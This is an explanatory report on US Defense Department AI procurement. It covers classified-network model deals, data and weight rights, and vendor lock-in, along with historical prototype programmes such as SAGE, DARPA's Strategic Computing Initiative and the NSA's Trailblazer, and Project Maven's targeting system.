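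Classified work runs on separate networks. OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to supply its systems to one of them, as the department's relations with Anthropic were collapsing, according to *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 1 May the department announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, its labels for classified networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Oracle later became the eighth, and *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) listed it in July among the suppliers at those levels.

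The department described the purpose as "lawful operational use", a phrase close to the one Hegseth had ordered officials to put into contracts. It did not immediately answer when Noury, a reporter for Military Times, asked about the financial terms. For the 2025 awards, outsiders could at least compare the ceiling with the amount obligated, but the May announcement included neither figure.

### Weights, data and improvements

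A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the right software and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's involvement.

Under the usual procurement rules, the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it can generally use the software as it likes, including by giving it to another contractor. If a firm developed a commercial product with its own money, the government normally accepts a licence. OpenAI, Google and their competitors spent far more on training than the department has committed to their prototypes, so they almost certainly still own the weights. Classified networks cannot depend on the public internet, so a copy of the weights may have to be stored on one, but having the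 copy does not give the department the right to alter it or give it to a rival. An other transaction agreement could include different terms, but the CDAO's announcement of the 2025 awards does not mention ownership.

The department has a stronger claim to its own data. Contracts still need to settle what a supplier may do with that data, such as whether it may train its next commercial model on it. Officials in charge of some of the government's more established AI projects told GAO that agencies should prioritise owning data over acquiring algorithms. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to cover data, intellectual property and lock-in in their AI contracts, but its guidance exempts national security systems, which include most of the military uses relevant to this report.

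A buyer can lack the right to share a model's results. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a system that estimated storm damage from aerial pictures, then found that it could not share the results with other federal agencies or the states because it had not obtained the necessary rights when it awarded the contract.

Ownership of improvements is harder to divide. Anthropic's 2025 award involved building prototypes with the department's data, according to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. If a firm adjusts a model using intelligence reports, the result depends on both the firm's weights and the government's data. The department could negotiate to own the adjustments, but they would usually be useless without a licence for the underlying model. The firm also learns what military users ask for and where its model fails. Unless the agreement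 forbids it, the firm can use some of that knowledge in products for other customers.

### Vendor lock-in and the use of several suppliers

An office usually gets locked in to a supplier through reasonable decisions. It chooses a model with security clearance. Its staff learn which instructions work, connect the model to their files and build tools on top of it. By July 2026, GenAI.mil users had made more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to Edwards. If the supplier then raises its price or withdraws, the office has to rebuild and retest its tools as well as buy another model.

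Low introductory prices can speed this up. In September 2025 the GSA (2025), which negotiates many purchases for the whole government, announced that federal organisations could have Grok for 42 cents each. It had made a similar deal for ChatGPT that August, at one dollar per agency. A year later it announced a new arrangement for ChatGPT, in which agencies pay for what they use at a discounted rate. An agency that adopted ChatGPT when it was nearly free would find it hard to give up once it had to pay for use. Still, the firms may simply have wanted to help agencies try their products, and paying for use is a sensible way to buy software.

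The Army received proposals for targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licences alone would have cost more than $500 million annually. The Army rejected the proposals and looked for cheaper terms, GAO reports. It could refuse because the vehicle was still in development. It would have been in a much weaker position with a finished fleet that depended on the software.

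An unnamed official told Vincent that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". Having several suppliers lets officials compare prices and gives them an alternative, which is why the department could turn to OpenAI so quickly when it fell out with Anthropic. But changing models is harder than signing a new contract. Different models respond differently to the same instructions, so analysts may have to recheck their tools one by one.

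The eight companies on the classified networks also can't all replace one another, because they supply different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX offer leading models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly provide cloud computing, and Nvidia is best known for the chips that most of the others use. If a model fails, another data centre can't replace it. Reflection may be more useful than its size suggests, because since 2025 it has focused on open-weight models, which customers can download and keep. The supplier can stop updating such a model but can't easily take it away.

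Another risk is that the department becomes locked into several suppliers' products instead of one. In February 2026 BGR quoted a defence official who called GenAI.mil "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". An agent made in Gemini does not automatically work in ChatGPT. To move it, the department needs to keep its own copies of the instructions, data and test cases, in a form that any supplier can use. It also needs to avoid depending on the firm that connects the models to everything else, as Palantir does in Maven. Hegseth's order for replaceable parts and documented connections would address both problems if programme managers enforced it.

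### The case for flexible contracts, and the case against

Supporters of other transaction agreements point first to speed. One official told GAO that firms typically submitted proposals one to two months after a solicitation, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. Several Army officials said that internal reviews were at least two months shorter. These savings matter because a leading model can be out of date within months. But negotiations can take a long time if every term is negotiable. The awards in GAO's sample took from about one month to 16, and the department's own guide calls it a myth that these agreements are always faster.

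They also give the department access to firms that would not otherwise work for it. Many commercial companies don't have an accounting system that meets government standards and don't want to build one for a single customer. In two Army programmes, small suppliers struggled with the cost rules when the work moved to a standard contract. In one, the prime contractor solved the problem by buying the supplier. This is a good argument for flexibility, at least for specialised firms with something new to sell.

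The case for the flexible agreement is weaker for finished chatbots, because the ordinary rules already have simplified procedures for commercial products, and agencies have used them to buy AI licences. The flexible agreement makes more sense when the department wants a firm to adapt its model to military work and neither side yet knows what will succeed.

The main objection is that the department gives up information and outside checks. It gets less cost data, so it may overpay. Fewer losing bidders can protest, so officials have less reason to fear scrutiny of a poor choice. The public may also learn very little, as with the vague announcements of the 2025 awards. Some agreements let the supplier withdraw without the government's consent, whereas under a standard contract generally only the government can end the deal early. A firm with strong views about how the armed forces use its model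 might value that right, but its withdrawal could leave a commander without a tool in the middle of an operation.

The word "prototype" can also lower expectations about testing. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, the AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts might not need a formal risk assessment. But she argued that one was essential for the frontier AI awards, because the department had said it would use the models for critical national security problems. She noted that an independent assessment has long been a core requirement for safety-critical military systems.

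A good negotiator can restore most of the missing protections. An other transaction agreement can require cost data, independent tests, a copy of the model's weights if the supplier withdraws, or help in moving to a competitor. But the officials who write these agreements need to know what to ask for, and the firms know far more about the product. One part of the department told GAO that it had turned down requests for production agreements because it had too few experienced people to handle them. Officials expected the shortage to get worse if the department used more of these agreements while cutting its contracting staff.

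## How contractor-built prototypes performed, from SAGE to Trailblazer

Officials usually have to judge a prototype by trials that are easier than its real job. How much they learn depends on who designs the trials and what the firm gains by passing them. Three American programmes illustrate this. The Air Force wanted SAGE to direct the defence against Soviet bombers. DARPA wanted the Strategic Computing Initiative to produce machines that could see and reason. The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted Trailblazer to find useful intelligence in the world's digital traffic.

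### SAGE

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane landed in Alaska with radioactive debris collected east of the Kamchatka Peninsula, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The debris came from the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Air Force had no dependable way to stop bombers from carrying others to American cities. Its radar operators plotted aircraft by hand and reported them by voice, so a large raid would have overwhelmed them. In the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer would combine reports from many radars, work out where each aircraft was going and help officers direct fighters towards it.

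MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to work on the problem. According to IBM, the laboratory designed SAGE and made sure that the pieces worked together, while IBM developed and manufactured the computers and Burroughs oversaw communications between the sites. The programming was also a huge job, and in April 1955 a division of RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, began to help with it. In November 1956 the division became a separate company, the System Development Corporation, which started with a $20 million contract to continue the work, according to MITRE. MITRE itself began in 1958 as a non-profit company staffed by Lincoln Laboratory engineers, who took over fitting the system together.

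The laboratory first tested its ideas on the Cape Cod System, a small version in New England. Formal trials ran from October 1953 to June 1954, with test flights two afternoons a week. The trials showed that a computer could follow aircraft through several radars' coverage and guide fighters to them, and gave the engineers practice in keeping the machine running. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work, had invented a more dependable memory made of tiny magnetic rings, and his team installed the first bank of it two months before the trials. In the final design, each centre had two computers so one could take over if the other failed.

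The Cape Cod trials could not show how SAGE would perform in a war. The "attackers" were American pilots, and a Soviet raid would probably have included many more aircraft, some flying low to stay under the radar and others jamming it. The Sky Shield exercises of 1960 to 1962 are a much better guide to its wartime value. The authorities grounded civilian flights for hours while American and British bombers flew mock attacks on North America. Results that stayed secret until the 1990s suggest that most of the bombers would have got through. These results cover the radars and fighters as well as the computers, and engineers were still installing SAGE when the exercises began, so they don't prove that SAGE itself failed. But the public paid for the system for decades without seeing them.

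The threat had also changed by then, as the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, a year before the first SAGE centre opened. SAGE could not defend against missiles, and its centres were large buildings above ground that a missile could easily destroy.

SAGE's total cost is commonly estimated at $8 billion to $12 billion in 1964 dollars, several times the cost of the wartime atomic bomb project. The Air Force completed a working network in the early 1960s and ran it into the 1980s. The technology also contributed significantly to civilian air traffic control, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)*. IBM learned to mass-produce the new memory and used its experience to build an airline booking system. It is harder to say whether SAGE protected anyone. Soviet bombers never attacked, but SAGE may have deterred them or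 the Soviet Union may never have intended to send them.

No official or firm seems to have suffered for how little SAGE could stop relative to its cost. The contractors had delivered what the Air Force ordered. The Air Force, the secretary of defence and Congress were responsible for the decision to keep building after 1957, and none of them had an obvious moment to admit that the main danger had changed.

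### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 DARPA began a ten-year programme to develop what it called machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account. DARPA commissioned it, but a new office director decided to cancel the contract because he thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. He changed his mind twice, and the money ran out before the historians had finished. They never got complete access to the files, although they saw more than an outsider could have got by request.

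The programme's two founders had different ideas about research. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computers and AI software and see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for products. Japan had just announced an ambitious computer programme, which alarmed Congress and helped both men get funding. The published plan included Kahn's research and three of Cooper's products: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and battle-management software for the Navy. By the end of 1985 DARPA was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions, about half of them in industry.

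#### The vehicle

In August 1984, DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the Autonomous Land Vehicle for $10.6 million, with an option for $6 million more. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's computers would have to perform at least 10 billion instructions a second, while those of 1983 managed 30 or 40 million. Kahn's side of the programme was going to supply faster computers and better software, but Martin had to start with equipment it could buy because DARPA signed the research contracts after the vehicle contract. MIT did not get its contract for vision research until August 1985.

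DARPA also shortened the schedule by adding a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one originally planned, possibly to have something to show at the congressional budget hearings. The vehicle, a box on eight wheels with one large "eye" at the front, covered 1,016 metres of road in just under 18 minutes, slower than most people walk. The rules allowed it to drive without its camera for up to a quarter of the way, and it used the camera for 870 metres. DARPA claimed that the vehicle had gone more than 100 times as fast as any earlier autonomous vehicle.

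The vision software was much less dependable than this suggests. It could find the edge of the road on one run and lose it on the next. Shadows, mud left by other vehicles and fresh patches of asphalt all caused mistakes. In autumn, when the sun was lower, polished pebbles in the surface glittered and caused more. The engineers used a program that assumed the road was perfectly flat, because it ran quickly, and an outside observer worried that they were cutting corners to be ready in time. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the firm couldn't test it in a car park.

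University researchers had expected to try their own software on the vehicle, but Martin was usually too busy preparing for the next demonstration. After the first demonstration, Martin's engineers concluded that they had wasted too much time on things "not appropriate to proof of concept". Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University feared that the researchers would become mere subcontractors helping Martin meet its targets. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had worried about this from the start, and he backed Carnegie Mellon's plan to build its own vehicle, Navlab. This was a converted van that at first moved at ten centimetres a second, and the graduate students working on it rode inside.

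Martin's vehicle improved. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, got it to drive across open country on a route it had planned from a digital map, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. In November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, above the target of 10, and steered round plastic dustbins. The next day a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven", and complained that the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques. Kanade worked on the rival vehicle, so he was not a neutral judge, but others on the panel probably agreed with him. DARPA soon dropped the targets and in April 1988 cancelled the project, whose first phase had cost more than $13 million. The Army had never shown much interest. One officer complained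 that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, although nobody planned to use it in battle.

#### The cockpit and the fleet

DARPA and the Air Force chose two teams for the Pilot's Associate in February 1986. Lockheed's team got $13.2 million and McDonnell's got $8.8 million. The firms also contributed half the cost, because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter aircraft. Each team was to build five cooperating programs that would plan the mission, watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot.

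At a demonstration in March 1988, McDonnell's team did poorly and Lockheed's did extremely well. DARPA then ordered the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something ready to install in an existing aircraft. A presidential commission had recommended that the agency do more to get prototypes into the field, and Congress was asking for results. The Lockheed engineers switched to a safer design. Officials called the final demonstration, in June 1992, an "unqualified success". Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, thought it was a failure and wrote that the behaviour of the cockpit displays "was anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such assistant was in operational use by the end of the decade.

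The Navy's software did best. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room near the operations centre at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor. They gave it the same data as the headquarters, but kept it separate so that a mistake could not affect real ships. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong. One program, FRESH, monitored the readiness of ships and helped to assign them to tasks. By 1987 it was doing in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely.

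A second Navy program, built mostly by Carnegie Mellon to warn an aircraft carrier group of threats, went to sea on the *Carl Vinson* in 1986. It was useful, but too slow to keep up with events. Its developers had no security clearances and didn't want them, so Navy staff removed all the secret information from the program before sending it back for improvement. The developers then had to make up data, guessing what the real data looked like.

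#### Why DARPA changed course

Roland and Shiman count $1,000,417,775.68 in spending over the initiative's life. They call it a failure by its own standard of machine intelligence, although parts of it succeeded. Software for recognising speech and understanding written English met or exceeded the plan's targets. Software that helped plan military transport is said to have contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the initiative spent on AI, but people who ran an AI programme had an interest in repeating that claim.

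DARPA moved away from its original goal for several reasons. Some of the technology didn't work well enough. Two companies had contracts to build general-purpose "expert systems", programs that apply a specialist's rules to new cases, but neither could make one that handled many kinds of problem. Budget cuts in 1986 took almost a third of the computing office's money. All the founders had left by then, and each new manager reorganised the work. Jack Schwartz, who took over the office in 1987, thought AI needed new ideas that money could not guarantee. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, and cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million in two years. He favoured faster computers, where the programme was making real progress. By the early 1990s DARPA described its computing research as a search for speed and no longer mentioned the original goal.

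The initiative ended on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked for a review of it. One manager, Stephen Squires, lost his job that August, after the General Accounting Office criticised DARPA's purchases of supercomputers and others accused it of favouring two suppliers. He was removed over that dispute, not because the agency had spent $1 billion without getting the machines it had promised. Roland and Shiman think Congress should demand a review whenever it pays for research on this scale. They also point out that by some estimates 85 percent of DARPA's projects fail. That is normal for risky research, but it is a weaker excuse when an agency won its money by promising three particular products.

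### Trailblazer and ThinThread

The NSA had long intercepted radio signals and telephone calls, but in the 1990s it struggled to keep up with email and the internet. Its director, Michael Hayden, signed the charter for Trailblazer on 24 March 2000. The agency planned to assemble the system largely from commercial technology and have a first version operating in fiscal year 2009. In 2002 SAIC won the main contract, worth $280 million, for a "technology demonstration platform". A SAIC subsidiary was also building the prototype for Total Information Awareness. The NSA's deputy director, William Black, had worked for SAIC before Hayden brought him back to the agency in 2000.

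A small group inside the agency, including William Binney and Edward Loomis, had already built a rival system called ThinThread. It sorted data as it arrived so that analysts would not have to store and search all of it. Its builders said it had cost about $3 million and hid the identities of Americans unless a court allowed officials to see them. Hayden chose Trailblazer as the agency's main system, but the NSA kept testing ThinThread.

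Binney, Loomis and their colleague Kirk Wiebe retired at the end of October 2001. They tried without success to get a hearing from the congressional inquiry into the 11 September attacks, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that sympathises with them. In September 2002 the three men and Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA for the House Intelligence Committee, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general. They alleged that Trailblazer was a waste of money, and that the NSA had ignored solutions to urgent needs and modified or suppressed studies. Thomas Drake, a senior official who still worked at the agency, became the auditors' key source.

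#### What the inspector general found

The audit took until December 2004. The public version of the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) came out only in 2011, after a Freedom of Information Act request, and censors had blacked out most of the findings. One surviving sentence, reported in Government Executive's *A Whistleblowing Precedent* (2011), describes the NSA as "inefficiently using resources" to develop a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available to its analysts.

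The NSA had received earlier warnings. In July 2001 outside experts found Trailblazer poorly executed and too expensive, in a review requested by the House Intelligence Committee. In September 2004 the agency's own inspector general reported badly justified cost increases and excessive labour rates on a contract for engineering support. Neither the experts nor the inspector general had an obvious stake in ThinThread, so the complaint was more than a dispute between rival inventors.

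ThinThread had problems too. A test team that examined it in March 2002 reported no technical issues that would hold it back and thought development was going smoothly. But ThinThread had hardly any documentation for users or installers, which the team considered a serious risk to successful deployment. It also had no written performance goals and no formal way to report faults. One person maintained the web pages through which analysts used it, and changed them when somebody telephoned or sent an email. A tool that was good for a few users at a trial site might therefore have been a poor one for the whole agency, at least until somebody did the considerable work of filling these gaps.

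The NSA rejected two of the auditors' six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Hayden replied that the world's most advanced experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's work. A few months later he told the Senate that Trailblazer was late and hundreds of millions of dollars over budget. The agency abandoned it in 2006. According to press reports, it cost more than $1 billion in total, though the government has never published a figure.

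#### What happened to the people who complained

Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from NSA managers. In July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Loomis, Wiebe and Roark to find out who had told the *New York Times* about the government's warrantless wiretapping. Prosecutors never charged any of the four. The agents searched Drake's home that November, and in 2010 a grand jury indicted him, partly under the Espionage Act. He had talked to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about Trailblazer but denied giving her anything classified.

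Most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents related to Drake's help to the auditors, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*. Prosecutors dropped the Espionage Act charges in June 2011, just before the trial. Drake, who had by then lost his career at the agency, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer, and the judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service.

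Nobody who ran Trailblazer faced anything comparable. Hayden became director of the CIA in 2006, and SAIC reportedly won the contract for a smaller successor. The searches alone don't show that the government wanted to punish the complaint about Trailblazer, because the FBI was investigating a serious leak. But an NSA employee who saw what happened to the five people behind the audit would have good reason to keep quiet about the next failing programme.

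### Why paying for demonstrations can backfire

Economists have a simple explanation for why a firm might produce an impressive demonstration but a poor system. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Extra pay for a measured task makes the agent work harder on it, but if the tasks compete for the agent's time, some of that effort is taken from the unmeasured tasks.

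In a simple version, a firm puts an amount of effort *d* into demonstrations and *r* into reliability. Both kinds of effort cost the firm the same, so its cost depends only on the total, *d* + *r*. The state pays a rate *p* for each unit of demonstration but nothing for reliability, because it can't observe it. If *p* is even slightly above zero, moving effort from reliability to demonstrations raises the firm's income without changing its cost, so the firm will put all its effort into demonstrations.

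Suppose the firm has 10 units of effort, and the state values each unit put into demonstrations at 1 and each unit put into reliability at 3. The state wants all 10 to go there, but if it pays only for demonstrations, the firm will put none into reliability.

| What the state pays for | Effort on demonstrations | Effort on reliability | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
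| A fixed fee, and the firm works less | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Reliability, if the state could measure it | 0 | 10 | 30 |

The state gets 10 when it could have had 30. The fixed fee in the middle row helps explain why employers often pay a flat wage even when they could measure part of the work and the worker would respond to a bonus, a puzzle that interested Holmström and Milgrom. With a flat fee, the firm has no financial reason to prefer one task, so it may as well do what the customer asks. It may also work less hard, but in this example the state still does better if the firm does only 4 units of work, as long as all 4 go to reliability.

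That result depends on the firm doing some honest work without extra pay. Engineers might do it because they take pride in their product, or a firm might because it wants its customer to come back. A firm with neither motive could take the fixed fee and do almost nothing, in which case the state would have been better off paying for demonstrations.

The model also assumes that the two tasks compete. If a demonstration is realistic enough that only a reliable system can pass, preparing for it means making the system more reliable. Officials can therefore reduce the problem by making trials harder to pass with a special-purpose fix, for example by choosing the road on the day or letting someone other than the contractor set the test.

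Holmström and Milgrom also suggest that an employer give the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent, with strong incentives, and the tasks that are hard to measure to another, with a steadier income. A bonus for the first kind of work then won't distract anyone from the second.

### How well the model fits the three programmes

The Autonomous Land Vehicle is the best match. Martin Marietta had to pass demonstrations on a schedule set by DARPA, so its engineers chose software that would pass them rather than software that might work in more places. Neither DARPA nor the company needed to be dishonest for this to happen.

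Even here the model explains only part of the failure. In the worked example, effort on reliability always produces reliability. Carnegie Mellon's researchers did not have to give the demonstrations and had several more years, but in 1991 they still thought no single vision system could handle every kind of road. If Martin had spent all its time on reliability, it would probably have built a better vehicle that still could not do what the plan promised.

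DARPA also more or less tried dividing the work. Martin gave the demonstrations while Carnegie Mellon did the slower research on Navlab. Navlab did well, and its successors were still running years after Martin's vehicle was gone. But little of the research reached Martin's vehicle, because the groups used different computers and wrote incompatible programs. Separating the tasks protected the research from the demonstrations, but somebody then had to combine the results, and that work was also hard to measure.

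The Pilot's Associate fits the model less easily. Lockheed's team gave its best demonstration while it was free to experiment, and did worse after DARPA told it to deliver a dependable product. The model can still fit if exploration had become the unrewarded task. But because the model can explain both too much demonstrating and too little experimenting, applying it requires good evidence about what the firm was rewarded for. Much of the reward lay outside the contract, since both firms were spending their own money in the hope of building the next fighter. Lockheed's team won the fighter competition in 1991, though there is no sign that the cockpit software decided it.

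FRESH supports the model as a case where the customer could see how reliable the system was. Naval officers used the program on real fleet data and could tell when it gave a bad answer, so the developers could not easily please them with a system that worked only on the day of a demonstration. It also helped that the task was easier than driving, since a list of ships and their faults is much tidier than a sunlit road in Colorado.

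Trailblazer mostly does not fit Holmström and Milgrom's model. If SAIC had neglected invisible work to produce visible results, there should have been some good visible results, but the public record contains hardly any. Excessive labour rates and unjustified cost increases are more ordinary problems, which can happen when the customer reimburses costs and doesn't watch them closely. The NSA's managers also had warnings from 2001 onwards, and were more unwilling to act on information about the programme than short of it, whereas the model assumes a principal who acts on what it knows. The censored parts of the audit may contain better evidence for the model, but they could just as easily make the managers look worse.

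ThinThread is another exception, because its builders worked for the government and had no contract to win and no bonus for a demonstration. According to the auditors, they still concentrated on showing the prototype at the pilot site and left the manuals and fault reports for later. Salaried engineers have no financial reason to neglect dull work, but they may still prefer the interesting part, and a team fighting for its project's survival needs something to show its bosses. Building a system inside the government would therefore not have solved this problem by itself.

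Contractors' incentives explain SAGE least well of all. Its builders put much effort into reliability, partly because the Air Force could see when a computer broke down. Lincoln Laboratory and the System Development Corporation were also non-profit organisations, so they had no shareholders to profit from a successful showing. Nobody could measure how the network would perform against a real attack. The contractors knew no more than the generals about how many bombers would get through, and a different contract would not have changed that.

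## Project Maven

When Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded Project Maven in April 2017, he told its staff to add AI to existing military systems in 90-day sprints. By contrast, the NSA had planned to spend about nine years on the first version of Trailblazer.

His order, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), set a narrow first task. In the campaign against the Islamic State, American drones were filming more video than analysts could watch. The new software would find objects in the video, classify them and alert an analyst. The team would have people label images to train the software, buy or adapt the algorithms, and find computers to run them on. The Department of Defense announced that it would start with 38 classes of object. *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum,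 2017) reported that the team was waiting for Congress to transfer $70 million.

Deputy Secretary Robert Work assigned the team to the under secretary for intelligence but had it report to Work himself every month. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, led it. The task suited a prototype because an analyst watching the same video can see whether the software has marked a truck or mistaken a shadow for one, so a contractor could not easily hide a bad result from its customer.

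### Google's part and the protest

The department's contract was with ECS Federal, a Virginia company, which brought in Google as a subcontractor in September 2017. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an email in which a member of Google's defence sales team told colleagues that Google would get $15 million over 18 months and that the budget should grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept took the larger figure as Google's expected revenue, though the email could also mean the budget of the whole programme. Because Google had no direct contract with the Pentagon, its name was easy to keep out of the news. Under the terms, neither side could issue a press release unless the other agreed. The saleswoman warned that the news would get out eventually and suggested announcing it first, but Google never did.

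Reporters revealed Google's role in March 2018. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. More than 3,100 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The New York Times. They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (IT-Online, 2018). About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019, The Intercept (2018) reported.

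The employees got roughly half of what they wanted. Google finished the contracted work before leaving the project. It published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but did not renounce military work. When the contract ended, another company took over and used Google's ordinary cloud computing for some of the work, according to an executive's email obtained by The Intercept (2019).

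In February 2025 Google removed the pledge about weapons from its public principles. In spring 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The agreement states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. The agreement also requires Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. About a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and the company told staff that it was proud to work with the military.

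Employees had less bargaining power by 2026. Technology firms had been cutting jobs, and a former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organise. Refusing had also become riskier for the company. Google had given up one contract in 2018, whereas the Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for rejecting similar terms.

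The protest by Google employees changed the company's policy for nearly seven years and changed which company built Maven. It did not stop the programme, and it may have made later protests less likely to succeed, because Palantir, which became the main supplier, was not similarly reluctant to do military work. The employees were right about where the project was heading. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, describes this as the first such public statement by the American military about individual strikes.

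### From video analysis to targeting

Cukor had always been interested in connecting intelligence to operations, and he found a partner in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps tried out new versions of the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised finding and firing at targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that ECS Federal recruited at least 21 companies and sometimes gave several of them the same task to compare the results. The companies' engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, and some firms worked at a loss or before they had a contract. In a much better result than Trailblazer's, the Defense Department's inspector general found in 2022 that the team had managed its contracts well and recommended that it write down its methods so that others could copy them.

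These exercises produced the Maven Smart System. Palantir began as one of the companies under ECS and later came to share the role of prime contractor. As the main integrator, it connects other organisations' data and models and builds the screens people use. Much of what passes through the system is not Palantir's own.

### How the Maven Smart System works

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public description of the system. CSIS, a Washington think tank, saw some of Palantir's unpublished documents. The system first collects data from sources that can include drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. The system also shows where friendly forces are.

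Computer-vision models then search the imagery. Each model learns from perhaps 10,000 pictures labelled by people and does one fairly narrow job, such as finding vehicles. When it finds an object, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the government, has produced many of these models.

Large language models use the findings of the vision models and human analysts to answer typed questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Analysts have also used them to prepare one-page reports for their superiors, according to BBC reporting summarised in TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Anthropic's Claude did this work until the department replaced it in 2026. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify "points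 of interest". This distinction may matter little in practice. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, calls the same phrase a euphemism for the locations that America passed to Ukraine.

The Maven Smart System shows a commander or targeting officer a map, on which they can add or remove layers of data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated it in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The user selects an object with a few clicks and sends it into a workflow. The software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After choosing one, the user can order the strike and watch the result through the same sensors. Stanley said that this used to take eight or nine separate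 systems.

People are supposed to make the decisions at several stages. An analyst confirms or rejects the software's label, a targeting officer decides whether the object should be a target, and the chain of command approves the request to strike. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). This explains who has the authority, but not how long anyone spends on a target. A click made after an hour's study looks the same in the workflow as one made after five seconds.

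### Money, users and operations

In May 2024 the department awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the system. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services.) The department's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system, so Maven's own share is unclear.

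The number of users is less certain. In 2024 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told a House committee that Maven had "tens of thousands". CSIS gives a reported figure of more than 20,000 for May 2025 and cites Palantir's claim that the number had doubled every six months for over two years. If there were about 20,000 users in May 2025 and the number was doubling at that rate, there would have been only about 10,000 at the end of 2024, which doesn't fit well with Sankar's figure. CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000 current users is a projection that assumes another year of the same growth. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) provides better evidence of Maven's spread, reporting that every combatant command was using it by March 2026. By September Stanley was describing uses in logistics and budgeting, according to Edwards.

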